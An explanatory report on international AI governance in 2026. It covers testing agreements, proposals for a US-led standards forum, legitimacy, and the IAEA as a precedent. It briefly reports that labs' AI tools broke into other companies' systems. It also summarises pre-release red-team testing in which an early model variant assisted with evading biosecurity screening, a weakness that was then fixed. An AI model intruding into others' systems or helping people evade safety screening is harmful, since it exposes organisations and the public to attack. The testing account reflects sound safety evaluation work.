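# An international forum for governing AI, and whether industry can set the norms

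## How rules for AI can be made across borders, and by whom

Frontier AI governance is the attempt to set and enforce rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. At the end of 2026, a few companies, usually called "labs" or "frontier developers", train such models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are American. Chinese companies such as Z.ai and DeepSeek publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify.

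People use AI models in nearly every country, and a model can cause harm far from the lab that built it. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Governments can legislate for their own territory, and the European Union has done so for its members, but no worldwide body can order a lab to test, change or withhold a model. During 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic asked governments to create international or US-led bodies to set standards. OpenAI proposed a US-led forum. The three companies also began planning their own standards body.

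### Testing by consent

Existing oversight depends mostly on AI labs' permission. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government office, tests new models, and labs have often given it access before a release, but they can stop doing so. In September, Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would reportedly not get access to new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

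The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it was renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with President Trump's campaign to have everyone call AI "super intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). Its job hardly changed, since the tasks listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page closely follow those that the U.S. Department of Commerce gave CAISI in 2025. The office is industry's main point of contact in the government. It signs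 voluntary agreements with developers, evaluates models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and helps industry write voluntary standards. It is also instructed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which would make it hard for the office to be a neutral host for any international scheme.

CAISI's testing agreements with AI companies are all voluntary. It signed the first ones, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 NIST announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

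### Six ways to make one rule

A norm is a shared expectation about how an actor should behave, whether or not the law requires it. A standard is a written specification of what to do or how to measure it, precise enough for someone to check compliance. For example, a norm might be that before releasing each new frontier model, a lab should test whether the model could help with biological weapons. That norm leaves open nearly all the details a standard would have to specify, such as which questions the testers ask, which version of the model they test, and what result counts as a failure.

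On 24 November 2026, NIST opened a draft of voluntary practices for public comment (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) defines "uplift" as the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. At least six kinds of arrangement could carry a rule on evaluating uplift across borders, and they differ a good deal in who would write, check and enforce it.

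The simplest kind of rule is a company pledge. The lab writes the test, runs it and reports the result, usually in a "system card", the document it publishes alongside a model. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) covers the biology tests that OpenAI published for its latest flagship. OpenAI devised some of these itself, including one that asks the model to predict which hypotheses 21 unpublished experiments will support. A lab that breaks such a pledge risks little more than embarrassment.

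A voluntary pledge can still give outside testers access to a model before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such test. The biosecurity group got access to the same model on 26 October, sent its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every one. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the public would probably never have encountered the problem, but the test exposed a real weakness in one layer of protection and led to a fix. This is about as well as a voluntary arrangement can go, yet it depended on OpenAI both to grant access and to act on the findings.

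In an unsupervised industry association, several labs write the test together and share the cost of running it. The association's staff or the members themselves check compliance. The heaviest penalty is normally expulsion, which has little effect on labs that never joined.

A self-regulatory organisation is also industry-funded, but it makes and enforces rules for its members, often under a government agency's supervision. The agency serves as a backstop that can step in when the organisation fails to enforce its own rules. Google has proposed one for AI, the Federal AI Regulation Organization, or FARO. According to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), a developer would certify itself to FARO before releasing a significantly more capable model, and established audit firms would visit every year. At first the auditors would focus on whether the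 company had followed its own stated process. If they checked nothing else, a lab could pass by running a weak biological test that it had designed itself. A supervised organisation's authority also extends only as far as its supervisor's, so its certificates would count in another country only if that country's government agreed to recognise them.

Standards from technical bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cross borders more easily. Committees of experts, many of them from companies, would agree on the text of the biological test. Checking a product or organisation against that text is called conformity assessment, and either the maker or an outside party can do it. ISO does not punish anyone for ignoring a standard, so a customer or a legislature has to demand the certificate.

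In a club of regulators, officials from national agencies agree on a common test, and each agency applies it with the powers it has at home. Their agreements are usually soft law, meaning rules that are not legally binding but that members may enforce by other means, such as shutting a company out of their markets. The nearest thing in AI is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which, as NIST notes, has published key practices for measurement. For now it is closer to a club of testers, since a member like CAISI cannot compel a lab to cooperate.

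Under international law, a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. Governments would negotiate the duty to test, each would pass a law placing that duty on its own labs, and national agencies or an international inspectorate would check compliance. Each government would hold its own labs accountable for skipping the test, and if it let a lab do so, the other parties could protest, retaliate or withdraw from the treaty. Pielemeier and colleagues report that Anthropic has suggested a treaty with China, modeled on the American-Soviet arms limitation talks of the Cold War (SALT), to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of still more capable ones.

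### Legitimacy and coverage

Legitimacy is the right to make rules for others, and people usually judge it in two ways. Input legitimacy depends on who takes part in writing the rules and to whom the writers answer. Output legitimacy depends on how well the rules work. If five labs privately wrote a test of AI models for biological risks, it might catch every dangerous model and still have little input legitimacy. An open process with two hundred delegations would do better on input, but it would have little output legitimacy if the delegations never agreed on a usable test.

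*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) offers the account of legitimacy that best fits international bodies. It distinguishes having the right to rule from being widely believed to have it, and sets a standard for having that right. A global institution should have the ongoing consent of democratic states. It should not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating basic human rights. It should deliver benefits that no feasible alternative would greatly exceed, and its conduct should roughly match its own procedures and goals. It should also give outsiders the information they need to judge all this, and room to contest the terms of its accountability. Buchanan and Keohane do not treat the conditions on injustice, benefit and conduct as strict requirements, but an institution that meets more of them has a stronger claim to legitimacy.

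People under a rule that is legitimate in this sense have some reason to comply because of where the rule came from, whether or not they like its content, much as club members have a reason to follow rules they have agreed to. A lab that runs the biological test only for as long as it finds the test sensible has not accepted anyone's authority.

The demand for information matters most in practice, because outsiders can rarely see directly whether a body performs well. Buchanan and Keohane compare them to a used-car buyer, who is entitled to assume the worst if the seller won't let a mechanic look at the car. The comparison fits some current American policy well. An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary, classified government testing of models' hacking abilities, and according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House did not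 publish the framework after finalising it in August. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the benchmark and decides which models meet it, with no outside party in a position to catch a mistake. There are good reasons to keep details of hacking tests secret, but they don't explain why the same official should set the standard and judge whether models meet it.

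Buchanan and Keohane's first condition is about states, so their account needs some adapting to fit a body that companies run. What legitimacy means for private authority across borders is less settled, and *The Elusive Basis of Legitimacy in Global Governance* (Bernstein 2004) surveys several ways of thinking about it. But one of Buchanan and Keohane's warnings applies directly to industry bodies. They point out that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. An industry body that answered scrupulously to the labs that fund it would have the same defect.

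A rule's coverage is the share of the relevant companies, countries and models it applies to. The five testing agreements described above are all with American companies. CAISI does evaluate Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2, but Z.ai put that model's weights on the internet in June 2026, and the copies cannot be recalled whatever CAISI finds. Coverage also depends on which models count as "frontier". Under the June order the threshold is classified, so outsiders cannot tell which models qualify.

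### Why companies might want rules, and governments might let them write them

A lab that tests its models when others don't loses time to its competitors. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra fell within the 22 days before release, and a competitor that skipped such testing could use those days to get ahead. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues against any pre-release review on these grounds. As Pielemeier and colleagues summarize his argument, a delay of even a month could cause the United States to lose its lead. But the same worry is a reason for labs to favor a common rule, because if they all wait, none falls behind the others. They could still fall behind labs the rule doesn't cover, which is why companies care so much about who is covered.

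AI companies would also like a single set of rules. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has called the current patchwork of American rules "regulation without transparent or complete rules." Companies want the public to trust their products as well, and NIST lists public trust among the goals of AI standards, along with innovation and less harm.

Large AI companies may also support demanding rules because these weigh most on small rivals. A biosecurity team, for example, costs roughly the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Participants in a policy dialogue summarised in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) made a similar point about overlapping obligations, which they thought fell hardest on smaller organisations and public bodies. Outsiders may struggle to tell this motive from a sincere concern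 for safety, because both can lead to a rule with exactly the same text.

Governments lack people who know how to test these systems. CAISI developed its first chemistry benchmark with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for public and private clients. The government chose the subject, and Scale wrote 600 questions and tried them on about 30 frontier models. FedScoop reports that the models usually answered questions even when they identified them as potentially useful for harm. Scale's head of policy told the outlet that policy decisions must stay with the government. This division of labour is sensible but imperfect, because whoever picks the questions also decides much of what counts as dangerous.

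A treaty would also take years. NIST's uplift draft is a voluntary document from a single agency, and its comment period alone lasts 90 days, about four times as long as SecureBio's entire pre-release window.

### How a voluntary norm becomes hard to refuse

A norm that starts out voluntary need not stay that way, and there are four main routes by which refusing it becomes expensive.

Market access is one way for rules to spread across borders. A government can make compliance a condition of selling in its territory, and a lab that would rather build one model for the whole world then has reason to meet the strictest large market's terms everywhere. Some participants in the dialogue that Tanner and colleagues describe expected the standards under the EU's AI Act to become a de facto global mark in this way, through a process that organisations outside the EU find hard to influence. The pressure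 to comply depends on how valuable the market is, and a lab can choose not to sell there.

Insurers and lenders can set conditions for AI labs because they stand to lose money if something goes wrong. In the eighteenth century, marine underwriters at Lloyd's coffee house in London began grading ships to learn what they were insuring, and owners came to need a good grade. An insurer could refuse to cover a lab's liabilities until an outside tester had checked whether its model could help people make biological weapons, and a lender could ask for the same check before financing a data centre. This approach looks weakest for the gravest risks. The losses from an engineered pandemic would exceed anything an insurer could pay, so a premium could not reflect them.

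Large buyers can write the test into their contracts. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the US government's purchasing, to help evaluate AI systems during procurement. If passing became a condition of sale, every lab that wanted federal customers would have to take the test, but a lab that only published open weights could ignore it.

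The last route is for a legislature to adopt an existing standard into law, either by making it compulsory or by treating compliance with it as evidence that a company has met a broader legal duty. The EU has worked this way for decades under its New Legislative Framework, in which the law sets the essential requirements and standards bodies fill in the technical detail. NIST's uplift practices are voluntary, but a statute could require labs to follow them as written. The people who shape a voluntary standard may therefore be drafting a future law, years before it is passed and with far less scrutiny.

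### The questions for each case

Buchanan and Keohane break accountability into standards that someone must meet, information about whether they meet them, and the ability to penalize them if they don't. With coverage added, these become four questions to ask about any body that makes rules, whether for nuclear reactors or AI. Who writes the rules, and who can change them? Which companies, countries and models do they cover? Who checks compliance, and can they inspect without being invited? How does the penalty for a breach compare with what the company or state stood to gain?

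## The proposal for a US-led international forum

OpenAI has been asking for some kind of international body since at least May 2023. That month Sam Altman, its chief executive, and two co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence*, a short post about AI systems far more capable than people. They expected the world to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants. An international authority would inspect AI systems above some threshold of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict how labs deployed them.

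In July 2024, Altman made a different proposal, a "U.S.-led global coalition" to ensure that a democratic vision for AI prevailed over an authoritarian one (Axios, 2024). Such a coalition would have to exclude authoritarian governments, whereas the kind of inspectorate he promoted in 2023 would need rival powers as members because much of its job would be checking on them. OpenAI's 2026 proposals draw on both ideas, so it is hard to tell whether China would be included.

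### From New Delhi to the June memo

At a summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, Altman said the world "may need something like the IAEA" to coordinate AI, and that above all it should be able to respond quickly as circumstances changed. The proposal takes up part of one sentence near the end of the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), and Altman didn't say who would join or what the body could make anyone do. Earlier in the speech he had warned that centralising the technology in one company or country "could lead to ruin", which is in slight tension with the American leadership OpenAI asked for later in the year.

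On 13 May, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, described a body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). He compared it to the IAEA, to which China belongs. One way to build it would be to connect CAISI, the American testing office, with the AI safety institutes that other countries have been creating. This version would be the easiest to set up, since many of the institutes already exist and no country would have to ratify anything. But CAISI tests models only when labs agree to it, and a network of such offices would produce better measurements but have no authority over labs. Even this may have been unacceptable to the White House, where officials had already indicated that they would reject worldwide governance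 of AI.

On 8 June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in *Built for broad benefit* (2026), calling for an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts and enable joint action, including "slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety research and society's defences could keep up. They argued that the pressures of commercial and national competition are hard to escape. Their competitors had been making the same complaint. According to Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race*, Anthropic also wanted an option to "slow or temporarily pause" research, and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both called a slower pace safer while insisting that they could not slow down alone.

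Altman and Pachocki wanted to "make it possible" for the world to slow down together, but their memo left open who would decide and whether a lab could refuse. OpenAI's domestic plans at the time were weaker still. The Institute for Security and Technology's provision-by-provision commentary, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's 2 June blueprint for American federal law cannot block a deployment. It is difficult to see how an international body could hold back an American model if the American government couldn't.

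The memo also announced that OpenAI was building an automated AI researcher, and that AI might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. Altman and Pachocki argued that alignment research needs this help. They may be right, but they were asking for a way to slow AI development while describing a project that would speed it up. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and new shareholders would have an interest in growth that a slowdown might reduce.

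### The access cut-off and the lunch at Évian

In the second week of June, the Trump administration shut down foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful new models, Mythos and Fable, on national security grounds. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that the order came from the Commerce Department and that Anthropic briefly pulled both models. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back around the start of July. OpenAI agreed to offer its upcoming GPT-5.6 models first to partners the government had approved.

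Days after the order, the leaders of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) met in the French town of Évian-les-Bains. On 17 June they had a long working lunch with the heads of AI companies. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that Altman sat between Trump and the president of Egypt and, according to an OpenAI official, was the first chief executive to speak. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Alexandr Wang of Meta also attended, as did the heads of smaller companies such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026).

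Altman asked for "an international forum for discussion" that would set globally accepted standards for testing, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and serve as "a venue for cooperation among nations". PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) takes this wording from OpenAI's briefing. A forum for discussion is much less than what Altman had wanted nine days earlier, a body that could help the world slow down.

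Lehane said afterwards that there had been "a coalescing" at the meeting around a forum for "the different democratic countries". A month earlier, he had been happy to include China. His account deserves some caution because he was promoting the idea and the meeting was private. PYMNTS found that no other attendee had commented publicly by the next day, and much of the other information about the meeting came from unnamed sources who spoke to CNBC.

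According to one of those sources, Amodei told the leaders that countries should cooperate on structured access to frontier models and on trade in chips and critical components, and that they should exclude China. He also said they should work together on the risks of AI in hacking, bioterrorism and intelligence. Hassabis asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" working closely with what he called the international democratic community. PYMNTS likened the proposed coalition to a NATO for AI. The comparison fits Amodei's version, in which members would share things they keep from an adversary. It fits Hassabis's less well, because a standards body could in principle publish its tests for anyone to use, including Chinese labs.

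Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, likened the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20's leaders created in response to the 2008 financial crisis and which he used to chair. According to CNBC's sources, he agreed that the United States could play a lead role in setting AI standards. The board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, and its standards take effect when members apply them at home. If the comparison holds, OpenAI and Anthropic correspond to the banks, which are not members of the board.

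### What the July article offers

Altman published a fuller version of the proposal in the Financial Times on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's summary, the forum would bring together government representatives, independent technical experts and others, and would be modelled on aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA. It would act as "a governance mechanism over the labs" and guard against commercial pressure to race unsafely.

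The forum would begin by establishing "accepted standards", which at Évian had been standards for testing. Countries could agree on the questions and scoring for a test of whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, and still disagree about what score is too dangerous. A shared test would be useful because labs wouldn't have to repeat the same work for every government. But to govern the labs, the forum would also need a threshold and some consequence for crossing it.

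The forum would also provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks". This could be the most valuable part for the many countries that have no testing institute and now depend on what the labs publish and what the American and British institutes choose to share. Evidence would be harder to get than in nuclear inspections, where inspectors can walk around an enrichment plant, because labs train frontier models inside data centres where outsiders see little. SecureBio was able to find the weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI had given it access. The forum's experts would also need the labs' permission unless the countries where the labs operate passed laws giving them access.

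In July, Altman added a promise of access. The proposal two weeks earlier was for a "venue for cooperation", but the forum would now make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Governments would accept the forum's standards, and in return their people and companies would get the most capable models. This resembles the nuclear bargain, under which states that accept inspection can get help with civilian nuclear power.

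Before June 2026, a promise of access in exchange for good behaviour would have given most foreign customers little, because they could simply buy access to American models. The Commerce Department's order showed that Washington could switch off a model abroad. Governments that had just watched this happen could see the forum as insurance against another cut-off. Lehane had said at Évian that he hoped standards would help to secure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". The forum would probably be good for OpenAI too, since a lab loses foreign customers in a cut-off, and an agreed list of countries in good standing would make sudden orders harder to justify.

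But membership would give little protection against losing access unless the United States accepted limits of its own. A member could follow every rule and still lose a model the next time the Commerce Department became concerned. Altman's formula sets out what participants must do to receive the technology. Washington would have to promise something in return, for example that it would restrict members' access only on published grounds and after giving notice. An American president might well refuse to accept such limits on a technology with military uses.

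### Amodei's separate tracks

By mid-July, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had each set out a plan in writing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares them. All three wanted outside testing before release and a body with international reach on American terms, but they differed over who should have final authority. Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, which would start with voluntary reviews. Amodei wanted a federal agency, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block a model's release from the day the agency opened.

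Amodei's agency would be a national institution, but it would also strengthen an international agreement. If the United States could legally stop a release, it could promise other governments that it would do so, and they could check whether it had. Altman's forum has no obvious way to ensure that such a promise is kept.

Amodei also treats sharing and restraint as different problems. Democracies would share models and chips with each other but not with China, and Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports, according to *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic has nevertheless suggested agreeing limits with China to slow recursive self-improvement, in the style of the Cold War arms talks. These positions are compatible, since the United States belonged to NATO while it negotiated missile limits with Moscow. An arms agreement doesn't require the parties to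 trust each other or to share anything except the means of verifying compliance. The chip controls could still make an agreement harder to reach, because Chinese negotiators may see little reason to accept limits from a country that is trying to deny them chips, although the controls might also give them something to bargain for.

### The Brookings reply

On the day Altman's article came out, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, replied to what the executives had said at the lunch. *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) treats the companies' offer as self-serving but worth accepting. It interprets the offer mainly as an attempt to avoid a different set of rules in every country, and Amodei had urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". Brookings recommends that governments help write the standards, along with civil society, and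 make them enforceable.

Industry standards usually cover technical matters, such as how a model connects to outside tools, and seldom deal with the technology's effects on people. The Brookings reply calls for rules on companies' behaviour as well. Companies that control models and computing power would have to let application developers connect to them, offer access to computing, and submit to audits of their conduct.

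On enforcement it points to two precedents from finance. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and non-compliance can lead to blacklisting in the financial markets. National regulators enforce the capital rules of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. (Brookings has the G7 creating that committee after 2008. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten founded it in 1974, and it was the Basel III rules that followed the crisis.)

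The precedents show that rules can be effective without a treaty. But the Basel rules work through national supervisors who already have power over banks, and CAISI has no such power over labs. The behavioural rules are mostly about competition, so a lab could open its infrastructure to every developer who asked and still release a model that helps people make weapons. Adding competition policy and more parties would strengthen the forum's claim to legitimacy, but also give the companies and the White House more reasons to walk away.

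### The September version

By September OpenAI was talking about slowing down again. Fortune (2026) reported that in late July more than 1,200 lab employees, including Amodei and Pachocki, had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. In an essay of 6 September, Pachocki argued that voluntary slowdowns should become "commonplace" until the industry had safety standards, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026). Three days later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) promised to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop".

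OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, set out the current form of the proposal, which combines American leadership, a mechanism for making national and international standards complement each other, and common measurements and incident reports. OpenAI wanted the US government to use CAISI and work with other countries on technical standards, including standards for recursive self-improvement. The decision to slow down would be based on an agreed standard, which labs or their governments would presumably apply themselves. This is easier to negotiate than an international body with authority over labs, but a lab could avoid slowing down by judging that its own model falls just short of the threshold.

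Two days later Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* that Altman called any level of catastrophic risk unacceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. Taken literally, that standard would stop nearly all frontier training. He also gave a more workable test, saying that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it will stay under human control. He asked for common standards that would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance, rapid incident reporting, and secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts.

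The proposal seemed to include China again. According to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), Altman recalled times when countries that compete "and don't always like each other very much" had come together over a powerful new technology. He was speaking to a council on which China has a permanent seat. Rivals can also exchange testing methods and incident reports without handing over their best models. Altman told the council that OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that both companies had released new models within the previous week.

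### Who would decide, and what refusal would cost

An industry-led body is one that companies found, fund and mainly run. Altman's forum does not fit that definition, and governments would control it if they held the votes. Altman told the Security Council that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and at Évian he warned the leaders not to cede their responsibilities to labs like his.

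The forum would still depend heavily on the companies. The labs know the most about their own models, and they own the technology that the forum is supposed to hand out. They also have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts needed for a complicated certification process, while most start-ups and open-source developers do not. Axios reports that critics fear regulatory capture for this reason. OpenAI has partly addressed the concern. Altman wants standards that don't lock in the incumbents, and Lehane would apply frontier safety requirements only to the handful of well-resourced labs at the frontier. That would exempt small developers from the testing rules, but perhaps not from having to show that they deserve access to another company's model. In September Lehane also promised to work with other labs on voluntary standards "with or without government support", so the companies'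 own rules would remain if governments rejected the forum.

A country that stayed out would lose access to the best American models. That could be a serious loss for Kenya, which has no frontier lab. France and Canada have their own AI companies, though these are not at the frontier. China would lose the least, because it has its own labs and already faces American restrictions. Every country's loss also depends on how far the frontier is ahead of the models people can download for free. Lehane expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier. If he is right, the penalty for refusing to join will shrink unless the frontier advances just as fast.

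A more basic problem with the bargain is that it puts pressure on the wrong party. The forum is supposed to restrain frontier developers, but withholding frontier models does not punish a company that makes its own. Axios describes Altman's plan as also using access to markets as leverage, which could put pressure on a lab. But member governments would have to keep a rule-breaking lab's products out of their countries, denying their own citizens and businesses some of the best models available. They might do this after a disaster, but it is harder to imagine them doing it because a lab skipped a test.

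### Does American leadership help?

The case for American leadership is mostly practical. The leading labs are American, and the US government is best placed to give them orders, as it showed in June. Even excellent standards would apply to very few frontier models if the United States were not part of the forum.

The June order is also the best argument against a US-led forum. PYMNTS, citing Euronews, reports that the cut-off deepened fears of an American "kill switch" when Europe and Canada were already trying to depend less on US technology firms. Buchanan and Keohane's test of legitimacy begins with the ongoing consent of democratic states, which means less if the leading member can cut off the others whenever it likes. CAISI would also be an awkward secretariat because it has been instructed to guard American technology against foreign regulation. In September, Gizmodo asked whether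 Beijing would trust Washington to define global standards; ChinaTechNews excerpted the piece as *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026). China aims to build alternative institutions, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, and a US-led forum may give other countries a reason to consider them.

The American government may not want to lead the forum either. The day before Altman spoke at the Security Council, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. Lehane argued in July that national legislation was critical for a US-led framework, and OpenAI made the same point in *Keeping America out in front on AI*, writing that leadership abroad starts with "getting our own house in order". Lehane was still urging Congress to act in September. That month, Washington instead produced a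 voluntary accord between Trump and AI companies. Altman called it "much better than nothing", according to *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start* (Stan, 2026). The accord deals with American companies and doesn't create anything that other governments could join.

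## The International Atomic Energy Agency as a model

The IAEA, which OpenAI has cited as a precedent since 2023, can inspect nuclear plants in most of the world and report to the UN Security Council a government that breaks its commitments. It could do almost none of this when it opened in 1957, and it spent its early years mainly promoting nuclear technology. Most of the countries it now inspects agreed to inspections only under a separate treaty, which came into force in 1970.

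### From the Baruch Plan to binding inspection

Governments were discussing nuclear inspection within months of Hiroshima. In March 1946 an American report, largely the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority that would do nuclear work itself as well as police it. The reasoning, as Los Alamos National Laboratory summarises it, was that a body that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise a new threat. An AI inspectorate that left all the technical work to the labs would have the same problem.

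Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, added penalties to it. He insisted on "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto, according to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. The Soviet Union would not give up its veto. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reports that the UN's atomic energy commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none on 30 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

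President Eisenhower tried again in December 1953 with a speech proposing an international agency. David Fischer, a diplomat who helped draft the agency's Statute and then worked there for 25 years, lists its four intended tasks in *Looking back*. The agency would draw down American and Soviet stocks of bomb material, hand the material out for peaceful use, check that the recipients used it peacefully, and serve as a clearing house for nuclear knowledge. By 1957 it had no prospect of doing any of these. The superpowers kept their stocks, uranium was plentiful, and a UN conference had already made most of the secrets public. The American government usually carried out any checks on exports.

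Eighty-one countries adopted the Statute in October 1956, according to Goldschmidt's *When the IAEA was born*. It probably helped that joining did not oblige a country to accept inspections. With nothing to inspect, the agency turned to technical assistance and radioisotopes, neither of which the Statute mentions. In 1959 its board approved the first inspection agreement, for one small Japanese reactor, despite vigorous opposition. Soviet delegates called the system a "spider's web" for trapping developing countries. The 1961 rules required inspectors to give at least a week's notice, use the airports and routes the host government chose, and accept an escort everywhere.

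In 1963 the Soviet Union unexpectedly gave the system its full support. Fischer (2007), in *Nuclear Safeguards*, attributes this to the thaw after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet break with China and, above all, fear of West Germany's nuclear programme. With both superpowers in favour, the agency had rules for almost every type of plant by 1968. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in March 1970 and required members without nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear material under inspection. West Germany and Japan, the two countries whose neighbours worried most, did not ratify it until 1975 and 1976, more than twenty years after Eisenhower's speech.

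### How inspectors follow the material

"Safeguards" is the agency's name for its accounting and inspection measures. A government first declares its nuclear plants, including their layout and the form, quantity, location and flow of the material inside. Each plant then keeps accounts of its material. The opening stock, plus whatever arrives, minus whatever leaves, should equal the closing stock, and any difference is called "material unaccounted for". Measurements of powders and liquids are never exact, so the agency uses statistics to decide when a difference is suspicious. The IAEA glossary of 2001 gives two standard probabilities of detecting a diversion, 90% and 20%, and a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

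Inspectors use seals and cameras to keep watch between visits. If a seal is broken, they can no longer rely on their last count, though the break doesn't prove theft. During a visit, they count items, take measurements and send samples to a laboratory outside Vienna. They also have to assume that the operator may be trying to fool them. The IAEA's 2022 glossary describes dummy fuel assemblies, false records, and material borrowed from another plant for the length of the inspection.

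If the agency's staff cannot explain an anomaly, the matter goes to the 35-country Board of Governors. The Board can find a state in breach of its agreement and report it to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The Council's five permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

The IAEA measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, that is 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that in June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. At 60%, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

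The time limits come from a similar estimate. Iran held this uranium as a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and the agency estimates that turning such a compound into metal bomb parts takes one to three weeks if the necessary plants are ready. It therefore aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month. The agency last had access to the stockpile in June 2025. On 30 July it told Iran that a check was overdue, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In November 2026, about seventeen months after it last had access, the agency still did not know where the uranium was.

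These figures depend less on physics than they appear to. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, while the agency uses 8 kg. If the agency adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its members would have to pay for the extra inspections. Any threshold for dangerous AI would face the same pressure from costs, with much less physics to base it on.

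### Iraq, Iran and the limits of consent

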